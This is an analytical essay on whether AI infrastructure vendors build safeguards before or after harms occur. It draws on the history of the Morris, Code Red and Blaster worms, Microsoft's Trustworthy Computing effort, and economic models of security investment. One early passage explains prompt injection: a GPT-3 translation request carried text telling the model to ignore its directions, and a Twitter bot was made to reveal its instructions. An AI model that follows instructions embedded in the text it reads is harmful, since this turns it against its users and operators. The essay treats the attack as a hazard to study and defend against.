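# Do safeguards built on request arrive in time? Demand-triggered and anticipatory safety engineering at AI infrastructure vendors

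## What the question asks and how a safeguard is dated

An AI infrastructure vendor is a company or project that supplies what others build AI products on. Some rent out cloud hosting. Others sell access to a model through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive an answer. Still others maintain protocols, agent frameworks and agent platforms. Most people never deal with these vendors directly, but the vendors' settings carry over into the products built on their software.

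Each vendor repeatedly faces the same choice when somebody points out a way its product could do damage. It can build a safeguard immediately, which uses engineers' time, and perhaps tries customers' patience, for a danger that may never materialize. Or it can wait until customers or regulators ask for one, and meanwhile build features that people already want. There is a serious case for waiting, which economists have modeled formally since 2001. The risk is that the request comes from a customer who has already lost something.

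A demand-triggered safeguard is a protection that a vendor builds, or turns on, because customers or regulators asked for it. An anticipatory safeguard is one the vendor builds for a foreseen harm before either group asks. The question is whether demand-triggered safeguards tend to arrive before or after the harms they address.

Much of the recent evidence concerns agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools with limited human involvement, such as reading a mailbox, running code or placing an order. The term has no settled definition, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, applies four working tests instead of proposing one. To qualify, a system had to do most of a task without its user, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside the conversation, and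 cope with loosely worded instructions. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, begun at the AI company Anthropic, for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples. In the simplest one, Goodside asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the directions above it and print a boast, which it did. The attack works because the developer's instruction and the inserted text reach the model as a single string. Database software has a similar weakness, which programmers fix by passing the command and the data separately. Willison hoped the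 same fix would work for language models, but wrote in April 2023 that it looked close to impossible with their current design. Any judgment that a vendor was late therefore has to consider whether it waited or whether nobody knew what to build.

### Where requests come from

Requests for safeguards have causes, which makes it harder to separate demand-triggered safeguards from anticipatory ones. Suppose an intruder steals the data in a company's cloud storage, the company's lawyers call the host, and a year later the host releases a safeguard against such thefts. The host built the safeguard on request, but the theft prompted the request, so the safeguard had to come after the theft. If most requests start this way, a finding that demand-triggered safeguards arrive late is nearly true by definition.

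Official advice sometimes recommends the same sequence. In 2023 the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and many partner agencies published joint guidance on secure design, which also covers makers of AI systems. The agencies want vendors to consider turning on an optional setting by default, at no charge, after a break-in that the setting would have prevented. A vendor that does so is responding to an incident and to a regulator's general advice, possibly without any customer having asked for the change.

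A request for a safeguard can also come before any harm. Techzine's *Fifty years of security by design*, a report on a talk by Bibi van den Berg of Leiden University, gives the example of the Orange Book, which set out the US military's requirements for computer systems in the 1980s. In her account, the military did this because the amount of sensitive data on networks was growing, and she names no particular disaster. A buyer with its own experts or a regulator can make this kind of early request.

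Most buyers are not armies, though. Vendors argue that few customers request security features. The agencies that issued the 2023 guidance reply that few customers will call to complain, and that not all of them understand what the features would do for them. A lack of requests is therefore poor evidence that nobody needs a protection. The agencies want buyers to ask vendors hard questions when they purchase, and they call for a "secure by demand" culture. If buyers did this, demand-triggered safeguards could arrive early. Van den Berg's history gives some reason for doubt. Computer scientists had written down the main design principles by the early 1970s, but the industry went on to sell protections as add-ons, which earned good money, whereas careful design delayed product releases.

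### Five dates and a lag

The phrase "in time" runs several questions together. Five dates pull them apart, and the table sets each beside an invented case.

| Date | What happened on it | Invented case | Months from first harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard date | Someone first publicly described or demonstrated the danger | January 2020 | −24 |
| First-harm date | The danger first did documented damage to someone outside a test | January 2022 | 0 |
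| Availability date | Users could first turn the safeguard on | July 2022 | 6 |
| Default date | The safeguard came switched on for new users | January 2025 | 36 |
| Coverage date | At least half of the systems at risk were using the safeguard | July 2026 | 54 |

The lag is the time from the first-harm date to one of the three safeguard dates (availability, default or coverage). If the safeguard date comes first, the lag is negative and is called a lead.

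How late the safeguard was in the invented case depends on which users are considered. It was six months late for a customer who reads release notes and changes settings. It was three years late for a newcomer who accepts the default settings, because until January 2025 the safeguard was opt-in, meaning it was available but off until the user turned it on. For the systems at risk taken together, it was four and a half years late. A vendor defending itself will cite six months and a critic will cite four and a half years, and both figures are correct. The vendor also had two years' warning. If it had shipped the option in July 2021, the safeguard would have been six months early by its availability date, but a newcomer in 2024 would have been no safer because it would still have been off by default.

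For car safety features, the dates can be about two decades apart. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), automatic front braking first appeared in model year 2006. By model year 2023 it was standard on 78% of new vehicle series, but only about 28% of registered vehicles had it that year. The institute predicted 51% for 2028, which would put coverage of half the fleet about 22 years after availability. Coverage lags partly because old cars stay on the road. The National Safety Council puts the average age of a US passenger vehicle at 12.8 years.

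Software that customers install and update themselves ages in much the same way. A hosted service doesn't have to, because its vendor can turn on a safeguard for every customer in an afternoon. Vendors usually don't, because adding a safeguard to a product already in use (a retrofit) is costly and often breaks what customers have built. A common compromise is to turn the safeguard on by default for new accounts and leave old ones unchanged, so the default date can come years before the coverage date.

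*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) used a forerunner of this method. It followed security flaws through birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting (when someone automates the attack so that people with little skill can use it) and death. It dated these stages for three flaws using the files of the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of computer intrusions. For one flaw, in a web-server program called phf, advisories explained the correction within weeks of disclosure in February 1996, but break-ins continued until November 1998, which the correction's availability date alone would not show.

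The first-harm date needs the most judgement of the five. On 15 September 2022, by Willison's account, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3, and strangers soon got it to repeat its instructions and threaten the president. If the start-up's embarrassment counts as harm, the first harm from prompt injection came four days after Goodside's examples. Requiring stolen money or data gives a later date and shortens every lag measured from it. Using the same threshold in every case matters more than which threshold is chosen.

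### What the evidence leaves out

Famous incidents are the easiest cases to find, but a sample of them is nearly useless for judging whether safeguards arrive in time. Scholars in comparative politics often picked cases because the outcome of interest had occurred in them. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in that field on cases selected without regard to outcome, and each time the conclusions differed. The problem is worse for safeguards, because every famous incident has a first-harm date by definition and became famous partly because nothing stopped it. A researcher who collects a hundred such incidents and finds a late safeguard behind each has mostly learned how incidents become famous. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh chose the three flaws with the highest incident counts, so their long tails of intrusion may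 be longer than those of ordinary flaws.

Incident databases widen the sample but keep much of the bias, because they draw largely on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, find that the databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse harm. A raw count also combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, adds that such databases lean towards large, English-speaking firms. Infrastructure vendors can be missing altogether. That study linked each incident to the AI system's provider and deployer and left component suppliers out of its main count, although including them did not change its results. Developers' internal records might fill some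 of the gaps, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse them.

The bias also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing pressures on the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on volunteers and the press. Growing interest in AI increases the number of reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger effect. If so, first-harm dates for recent products will tend to be too late, and safeguards will appear to have followed the first harm sooner than they did.

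A harm that a safeguard prevented leaves even less evidence. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, but *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) finds the equivalents less standardised in health-care AI and content moderation. An anticipatory safeguard that works perfectly has a hazard date and an availability date but no first-harm date. Average lags therefore exclude it, which makes vendors look slower than they are. A safeguard against a danger that would never have hurt anyone leaves the same dates, so telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as logs of blocked attacks or damage at a comparable vendor that lacked the protection. Company figures help only partly, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures mix harms that may have occurred with harms prevented, and that firms that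 invest more in detection report more violations.

Even when both the harm and the safeguard are on record, their dates are less reliable than they look. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to measure the gap between attack and fix for 3,758 software flaws that attackers had used. They found a dated fix for 15.7% of the flaws, and could not find the date the vendor learned of the flaw for any of them. Most of their attack dates recorded when a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. In their first measurement, 40% of the attack dates were wrong because a data collector had entered the publication of attack code as an attack. In the terms used above, this confuses the hazard date with the first-harm date. Correcting the error cut the number of flaws that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86.

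The recorded dates of the first harm and the fix are at best upper bounds, since each event may have happened earlier. An earlier first harm makes the true lag longer and an earlier fix makes it shorter, so we can't tell whether the recorded lag is too long or too short. If two events are dated only to the same month, we also can't tell which came first. A three-year lag would still be clear despite this imprecision, but a three-week lag might not be.

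A safeguard's lag also depends on whose harm it is measured from. If the danger in the invented case hurt 10 people in 2022, 100 in 2023, 1,000 in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025, the default of January 2025 came three years after the first victim but before 82% of the victims up to the end of that year. It still did not protect the 5,000 people hurt in 2025, most of whom presumably had older accounts that it did not cover. When harm grows with adoption, a safeguard that arrives years late can still come before most of the people it could protect are harmed. Reports of lags should therefore include an estimate of how the harm was spread over time, wherever one exists.

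### Signs that a vendor built on request

Vendors seldom document their motives, so calling a safeguard "demand-triggered" requires evidence that a request prompted it. The best evidence is a dated request from outside the vendor, together with a statement by the vendor that connects the request to the work. Public issue trackers, where users of a software project file complaints and proposals, often contain both, because the developer who makes the change can link it to the original post. A regulator's letter followed by a changed setting is nearly as good, particularly if the vendor cites the letter. Roadmap posts and release notes are the next best evidence.

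Vendors' own explanations deserve some suspicion, because claiming to listen to customers is good advertising. In an older blog post celebrating its seventh straight year as a leader in an industry ranking, the cloud host AWS wrote that about 90% of the items on its roadmap originated with customer requests. The figure is useful evidence of how AWS saw itself, but it does not separate safeguards from other features or show what had happened to the customers before they asked.

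Showing that a safeguard was anticipatory is harder. If there was no public request for it, the vendor may have anticipated the need, or a large customer may have asked for it privately. The case for calling it anticipatory is much stronger if a threat model or design document from before the release names the harm the vendor had in mind. The agencies' 2023 guidance asks vendors to publish high-level threat models and security roadmaps, along with figures on how many customers use a protection such as a second login step. Those figures would supply coverage dates, which outsiders can otherwise only estimate.

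Few agent developers publish much of this information. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index. They marked these entries "None found" and used "None" only for confirmed absence. The same distinction applies to customer requests, because a customer may have asked for a safeguard even if a search finds no record of it.

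## Personal computer software from 1988 to 2004, secured after the worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the first worm to disrupt the internet as a whole, which began spreading on the evening of 2 November 1988. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* cites estimates that it reached 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5–10% of the network. The worm infected the same machines repeatedly until some had no capacity left for other work, though it contained no instructions to destroy anything.

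One way the 1988 Morris worm broke into machines was through a buffer overflow. Many Unix machines ran a small program called fingerd, which answered questions about who was using the machine. Fingerd set aside 512 bytes of memory for each question and read the text with a standard routine, gets, that never checks whether the text fits. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra bytes spilled into neighbouring memory and overwrote the address of the instruction the computer should run next. The new address pointed into the worm's own text, so the computer ran the worm's instructions and opened a command line to the attacker. A program can prevent this by counting the characters and stopping at the limit.

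Experienced programmers knew about the danger of buffer overflows, and Spafford writes that the worm's lessons were not new even in 1988. A group at Berkeley released working patches within two days. But `gets` and similar routines stayed in C's standard library, and in 2003 Spafford still traced more than a quarter of reported flaws to buffer overflows.

The worm also got in through a debugging command in the mail program sendmail. Vendors and administrators often left the command switched on because sendmail was so hard to configure. Spafford heard much the same excuse in 2003 for the unneeded services that ran on a standard Windows installation: if vendors turned them off, customers would complain and call for help.

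### Code Red, Nimda and the halt of 2002

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through a buffer overflow in IIS, Microsoft's web server. The University of St Andrews' *The first Internet worm (1988)* describes the flaw as similar to the one Morris used. Microsoft learned of the worm on 13 July, and within two weeks ABC News reported more than 300,000 infected computers. A second worm, Nimda, followed in September. If the hazard date is November 1988, Microsoft had more than twelve years' warning, although few Windows machines were on the internet for much of that time.

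On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent every employee a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. If employees had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security." The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full, with a sceptical introduction. Gates had praised a change to the mail program Outlook, and the reporter replied that it had taken years of public humiliation to get that change. According to *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002), the memo began Microsoft's third security initiative in a year.

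Microsoft put more effort into this one. Steve Lipner, its director of security assurance, described it in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, about four staff members trained 8,500 people, repeatedly filling a 950-seat hall. From 1 February to the end of March, everyone who worked on Windows stopped developing it and looked for security problems, and a developer had to sign off on every file. Microsoft then rebuilt the server version of Windows with a compiler setting that detects many buffer overflows and makes the program fail instead of running the attacker's code. Lipner called the setting's effect on speed inconsequential.

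Lipner estimated that the halt took 1,400 to 1,500 work years, according to MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec Trustworthy Computing More than a Slogan* (2002), and thought a finance executive's cost estimate of $100 million was probably low. Microsoft also postponed the server release, which reached customers as Windows Server 2003 in spring 2003, about 21 months after Code Red.

### What changed the company's mind

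Users' complaints alone had not been enough to get Microsoft to act. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC said that users had been complaining loudly for quite some time and that he was surprised Microsoft was only now hearing them.

In the autumn of 2001 the complaints began to threaten sales. A senior analyst at Gartner, which advises companies on technology purchases, recommended that they consider alternatives to IIS. Cherry (2001) reported in *Get Secure, Stay Secure* that by early October the Windows division was reviewing its security programs and holding conference calls with key customers. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to rethink their use of IIS. Gates was also staking the company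 on a new platform, .NET, and wrote that people would not adopt it unless they trusted it.

However, Microsoft already had an internal team working on the problem. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000), a page dated 18 months before Code Red, described how the team trained programmers and reviewed designs. The team helped individual product groups but was too small to reach them all. Late in 2001 the .NET group stopped work to look for security flaws, which gave the Windows division a model to copy. According to Lipner, the plan to halt Windows development already had a schedule and senior approval in December, before Gates sent his memo. That month Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and left him a copy of his book on the subject.

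The dates suggest that the advocates supplied the plan, and that the worms and worried customers got them the authority to carry it out. Lipner describes roughly that order, with Microsoft first giving customers tools to lock down their systems after the worms, then asking how it could get ahead of the problem. He and Howard were advocates themselves, so they may overrate what advocacy achieved.

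Cost may also have mattered. In CERIAS's *What security push?*, Spafford repeats, but could not confirm, a Microsoft employee's remark that responding to a major flaw often cost close to $1 million. At that price, responding to a hundred major flaws would cost about as much as the halt.

The halt was therefore largely demand-triggered, but much of the demand came from customers the worms had already hit. Soon after the Slammer worm struck Microsoft's SQL Server database on 25 January 2003, Cherry (2003), in *Slammer Worm*, feared that every product group would need its own crisis. But according to Lipner, the SQL Server team had already stopped for a security review in 2002, so part of the problem may have been that reviewed code is slow to reach machines already in use.

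### Blaster and the firewall that was switched off

In mid-July 2003 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets programs on different computers call one another. The file-by-file review of 2002 had missed the flaw. A worm called Blaster began to exploit it late on Monday 11 August (Bekker, 2003, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*). The patch came out about four weeks before the worm, but it protected only people who had installed it. Windows XP could install patches automatically, but Microsoft shipped it with that feature switched off because of what Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* called "the Big Brother factor."

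XP had also included a firewall since its release in October 2001. It dropped incoming traffic that the computer had not requested, such as the traffic that carried Blaster, but Microsoft left it off unless the user ran a set-up wizard that turned it on. eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* concluded that the firewall would have protected users from Blaster, and that many never noticed they had it.

Within days of the outbreak, Lipner said new copies of XP would ship with the firewall on, and Microsoft bought newspaper advertisements urging existing users to turn it on. Russ Cooper, a longtime critic of the company who ran a security mailing list, told his readers that Microsoft had never before changed the defaults of a product already on sale. Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned the firewall on for all of a computer's connections.

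The table gives the dates for three safeguards, with the lag from the first harm in brackets. The hazard for the reviewed server software and the firewall is a worm that breaks into computers over the network, while the hazard for the patch is the specific flaw it fixes.

| Date | Reviewed server software | XP firewall | Patch for Blaster's flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | November 1988 | November 1988 | July 2003 |
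| First harm | July 2001 (Code Red) | August 2003 (Blaster) | August 2003 (Blaster) |
| Availability | Spring 2003 (about 21 months) | October 2001 (−22 months) | July 2003 (−1 month) |
| Default | Spring 2003 (about 21 months) | August 2004 (12 months) | Automatic installation still off when Blaster struck |
| Coverage | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

Blaster is the fairest starting point for the firewall because Code Red and Nimda both came before Windows XP, and Code Red attacked web servers, which have to accept unsolicited traffic.

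Lipner still maintained in 2003 that leaving the firewall off had probably been the right decision when XP shipped. His view was defensible because the original firewall blocked things people wanted to do, and users could make an exception for a program only if they knew which numbered network ports it used. Service Pack 2 let users approve a program by name and let companies manage the settings centrally. Microsoft still warned companies that turning the firewall on by default could interfere with remote management, file and printer sharing, and instant messaging.

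Seltzer (2004), in *Don’t Toss That Personal Firewall*, argued that a firewall on by default in the first version of XP would have prevented much of the damage from Blaster and other worms. But he had in mind a firewall that also interfered less with ordinary networking, which Microsoft did not have ready in 2001. Microsoft therefore needed some of the 34 months between XP and Service Pack 2 to build it. The company could have started sooner, though, and it announced the new default only after Blaster.

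### The Security Development Lifecycle and its results

Microsoft turned the methods of the 2002 halt into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which it launched in July 2004. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, set out what it required at each stage:

- **Requirements.** The product team gets an adviser from the central security team and sets its security goals.
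- **Design.** The team lists every part of the product that an attacker could reach. It then builds a threat model, which records for each component what needs protecting, how someone could get at it, how likely that is and what would stop them. Features that few people need should be off by default.
- **Implementation.** Programmers follow rules that rule out risky routines, scan their code with automated tools, review it by hand and feed the program malformed input to see whether it breaks.
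- **Verification.** While customers try the test version, the team carries out a concentrated review that includes old code carried over from earlier versions.
- **Release.** Two to six months before completion, the central security team conducts a final review. If it finds a pattern of flaws, the product team has to go back and deal with the cause.
- **Support.** The company investigates flaws that outsiders report and updates its tools and training to catch similar ones.

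The threat model is anticipatory, because engineers must write down harms that nobody has yet suffered. Lipner and Howard's colleagues ranked it the most valuable part of the process. Only software with little exposure, such as stand-alone games for young children, was exempt from the mandate.

In 2004 Microsoft published these counts of security bulletins, the notices it issues when it fixes flaws. The Windows row covers only bulletins Microsoft rated critical or important.

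| Product | Before | After | Period compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days after each release |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | 15 months each |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | 21 months each |

These products had been through only parts of the process, since the first product to complete all of it appeared in November 2005. The Windows count fell by 78%, but Microsoft later reported a 63% fall in serious vulnerabilities over the first year. eWeek printed a third comparison, 62 bulletins against 24, but did not say what period it covered. If that count ran from each product's release, Windows 2000 had about three more years to accumulate bulletins.

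All the figures are Microsoft's own, and the company decided what deserved a bulletin. It had no formal severity ratings when Windows 2000 came out, so it rated the Windows 2000 bulletins afterwards. There was no control group of similar products that did not go through the process over the same years. The two Windows versions were compared over equally long periods, but they faced different attackers and had different numbers of users. In the other two comparisons, the count might have fallen anyway, because people may already have found the easiest flaws in an ageing product. Lipner and Howard themselves wrote that the samples were small and that it was too early for conclusive claims.

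IIS is somewhat better evidence because Code Red had attacked it. Its new version needed one bulletin in two years, for a part that was not installed by default. But bulletins measure flaws rather than damage, and Blaster needed only one flaw. USENIX's *Musings* (2020) judges the whole effort more harshly, saying that the worms slowed down but administrators and users still had to install patches constantly.

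### Whether the market had failed

During the halt, four employees of the security consultancy @stake published *The Injustice of Insecure Software* (Germanow, Wysopal and colleagues, 2002), which called the state of software a market failure. They argued that customers buy features, so vendors race to add them, and each addition makes a program more complex and harder to secure. When a flaw turns up, the customer suffers the damage but usually can't repair the program, while the licence frees the vendor from liability. They estimated that vendors had spent less than $50 million on application security in 2001, against $8.4 billion on tools for designing and building applications. They based the smaller figure on the revenues of @stake and its competitors, and @stake sold the services it wanted vendors to buy.

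One reply is that buyers got what they wanted, which was new features at a low price, and that a vendor that spent an extra year on security would have lost them to a rival. Germanow and colleagues concede part of this. They describe consumers' appetite for features as unquenchable, and they credit faster product cycles with nearly doubling annual productivity growth in the 1990s, in which case delay would hurt everyone. Economists have since modelled when it pays to ship first and patch later.

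The reply is weaker for security than for features, because a buyer can try a feature but can't see a buffer overflow. Buyers who never knew about the risk did not choose it in exchange for a lower price. The preference also changed once the damage was visible. In 2003 Mike Nash, Microsoft's vice-president for security, told Time that customers had become more willing to set aside their privacy concerns about automatic updates. Even a fully informed buyer would have had little reason to consider the harm to strangers whose computers their infected machine might attack.

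## Economic models of waiting, from 2001 to 2026

Microsoft's long neglect of security may have been good business. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge University computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that the so-called Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", was rational in many software markets. A program becomes more useful to each customer as more people adopt it, and customers who have built on one product find it expensive to switch to another. Software may also cost millions to develop but almost nothing to copy. One firm therefore tends to take most of the market, so entering early is profitable.

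Platforms also need other companies to write software for them, and compulsory security protections make that software harder to write. Anderson gave this as the reason Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little or no security support. To attract developers, platform owners leave the burden of security to users. Agent frameworks and protocols compete for developers too, so their vendors face a similar temptation.

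The cost of an attack often falls on people who could not have prevented it. Anderson's example was fraud at cash machines. If a US customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while US banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's example that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computers but are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop those computers from being used to attack Amazon.

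Buyers could correct some of this by paying more for safer products, if they could recognise them. Anderson borrowed George Akerlof's example of a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers notice that only bad cars are left, and the price drops to $1,000. Vendors have the same trouble charging for security that buyers can't recognise. In a Bank of Canada model, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, firms can signal to clients how much they have invested, but they still invest too little. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) also warned that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment".

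### How much to spend, and when

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much a firm should spend, in its own interest, to protect one set of data, such as a customer list. The firm's expected loss is the probability of a break-in multiplied by the damage it would do. Each extra dollar of security lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

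In one of their examples, the expected loss is $400,000 and the best investment is $100,000. That investment halves the probability of a break-in, so the firm's total expected cost, including the investment, falls from $400,000 to $300,000. Spending more would reduce the expected loss by less than the amount spent. If the data were only half as vulnerable, the same formula would give an investment of about $41,000, or 21% of the new expected loss of $200,000.

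Gordon and Loeb analysed two broad families of curves relating spending to the probability of a break-in. In both, the best investment never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. They left open whether the bound extends to other curves, and it does not extend to all of them. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The firm counts only its own losses. If it bears a tenth of the total damage, the bound falls to 3.7% of what everyone together can expect to lose.
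- Everything happens in a single period, so the firm cannot choose between acting sooner and acting later.
- Security has no fixed costs, which rules out a safeguard that does nothing until somebody has finished building it.
- No loss is catastrophic.
- The probability that someone attempts an attack stays the same whatever the firm does.

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, relaxed the last assumption by adding an attacker who chooses how to respond. They found that the best investment was generally well above Gordon and Loeb's.

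One of Gordon and Loeb's results bears on dangers that nobody knows how to fix. In their second family of curves, protection becomes extremely expensive when data are very vulnerable. With one set of numbers, the firm should spend nothing on protecting data if an attack's chance of success is below about 10% or above about 70%. A vendor that spent little on preventing prompt injection in 2023 could have used this result to justify its decision, though the result would also have supported giving agents less access.

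In 2003 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn, treated the chance to postpone an investment as a real option, meaning a right but not an obligation to invest later. The option is worth more when the benefits are uncertain and when the firm can't get its money back. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) repeats the original example. A firm can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for a non-refundable $1 million. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the firm will know which.

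If the firm hires them immediately, it saves an expected $1.44 million over twelve months, for a net gain of $440,000. If it waits a month, it hires them only if the losses turn out to be high. It then gains $1.2 million with probability one half, or $600,000 on average. Waiting is therefore worth $160,000 more than hiring immediately, even though the firm goes unprotected for a month.

This advantage is easy to reverse. If the consultants would also have removed a 1% chance of a $20 million theft in the first month, waiting costs an additional $200,000 on average, and the firm should hire them immediately. It should also hire them immediately if waiting would raise their fee above $1.32 million, which would make the retrofit about a third more expensive than early work.

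Firms can also reduce the uncertainty by learning from other firms' losses, and Gordon and colleagues argue that sharing information about attacks would lead firms to invest sooner. Without it, firms tend to wait until they suffer losses themselves. Case studies of Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase found that the companies increased security spending immediately after their breaches. All four were chosen because they had suffered a major breach, so the studies can't show how often firms invest beforehand. The long-term financial damage was usually not significant, and the executives the researchers interviewed gave little, if any, thought to externalities.

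In testimony to the US Congress, *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon (2007) described a further bias towards waiting. The better a firm's security is, the fewer losses it observes, which makes the benefit of security hard to demonstrate. Executives also prefer projects that bring in revenue to projects that avoid costs, because the stock market rewards growth.

### Building now or after the harm

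A simple calculation combines shifted losses with the cost of a retrofit. It comes from none of these economists, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a safeguard costs c to build before release. If the vendor waits, harm occurs with probability p and does damage L, of which the vendor bears a share s. The vendor then retrofits the safeguard at k times the original cost. The expected cost of waiting is:

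p(sL + kc)

The vendor saves money by waiting whenever this is less than c.

Let c = 1, p = 0.2, L = 10 and k = 3. Society as a whole bears the entire loss, so s is 1 and waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × (10 + 3) = 2.6. Building now costs only 1, so it is the better choice for society. A vendor that bears a tenth of the loss faces an expected cost of 0.2 × (1 + 3) = 0.8, so it waits. It would build now if it bore more than a fifth of the loss, if the probability of harm were above one in four, or if a retrofit cost more than four times as much as early work.

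Waiting is sometimes right for everyone. If the probability of harm is 5%, waiting costs society an expected 0.65, compared with 1 for building the safeguard early. A vendor facing twenty such dangers would spend 20 to build every safeguard early. Waiting would cost society an expected 13, including the damage, because on average only one of the twenty harms would occur.

Retrofit costs give a vendor a reason to add a safeguard before release, but a reason to wait once the product is in use. Adding the safeguard then costs 3 whether or not the harm has happened, while waiting still costs society an expected 2.6. Even a vendor that bore the whole loss would therefore wait, although it would have built the safeguard if it had considered the same danger before release. Microsoft feared that a firewall would break file sharing and remote management, which would have been a retrofit cost of this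 kind.

The calculation treats the harm as a single event, but harm often continues until the safeguard reaches most users. L should therefore include all losses up to the coverage date. If the damage is 10 a year and coverage takes four years, waiting costs society 8.6. It costs the vendor that bears a tenth of the loss 1.4, so that vendor would also build now. A vendor that underestimates how long it takes to fix problems will wait too often.

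### Not knowing where the attack will come

Building safeguards early requires some idea of what to build. Anderson imagined an attacker, Paddy, and a defender, Brian, searching for flaws in the same large program. The program contains a million flaws, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one flaw. Brian has 10 million hours and finds thousands, but probably not Paddy's. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 flaws and have a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but Anderson's inputs give about 10,000 flaws and a 1% chance.

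Searching for individual flaws in advance is therefore a poor way to stop a determined attacker. Anderson saw more promise in fixes that remove many flaws at once, such as a compiler that handles a whole class of memory errors. Microsoft used a compiler setting of roughly this kind after its halt in 2002. Engineers can build a safeguard in advance without predicting the particular attack, as long as the safeguard covers that type of attack.

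Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The iterated weakest link*, built uncertainty about attack costs into a repeated game. A system has several weak points, and in each round the defender chooses which to protect. The attacker, who knows the costs, then targets the point that is cheapest to attack. Because the defender has only a rough idea of these costs, protecting several points in advance may waste money on ones that nobody would have attacked. A defender who waits sees which point was weakest and repairs it, but then faces an attack on the next one.

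Waiting is the better strategy when the defender is very uncertain, and building early is better when later upgrades are expensive. Böhme and Moore conclude that security practices the press condemns as lax may be reasonable. British bank cards show how attackers move to new targets. After banks introduced chips that shops and cash machines could check, criminals withdrew money with cloned cards at foreign machines that lacked the protection, and fraud in sales without a physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast.

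*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds security engineering before release to Böhme and Moore's game. In this version, the defender makes attacks more expensive by investing early and also learns more about the product's weaknesses. A threat model can therefore be worth its cost even if the vendor decides not to build most of the suggested safeguards, because it reduces the uncertainty that is part of the reason for waiting.

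### Reacting to attacks as a way of learning

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes the most thorough case for reacting. It represents a computer system as an attack graph. Each point is a state of the system, such as one in which the attacker controls the web server, and each edge is a move the attacker can make between states. An attack is a path through the graph, and the attacker collects a reward at every point on the path.

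The defender has a fixed budget to divide among the edges. If the defender spends d on an edge with attack surface w, the attacker pays d/w to cross it, so the same money has less effect on an edge with more to defend. No amount of money closes an edge completely. The defender aims to make attacks so unprofitable that the attacker goes elsewhere.

In each round, the defender divides the budget, and the attacker sees the division and chooses a path. The defender then learns which edges the attacker used and how large their surfaces are, but never the rewards. Edges that nobody has attacked remain hidden and receive no money.

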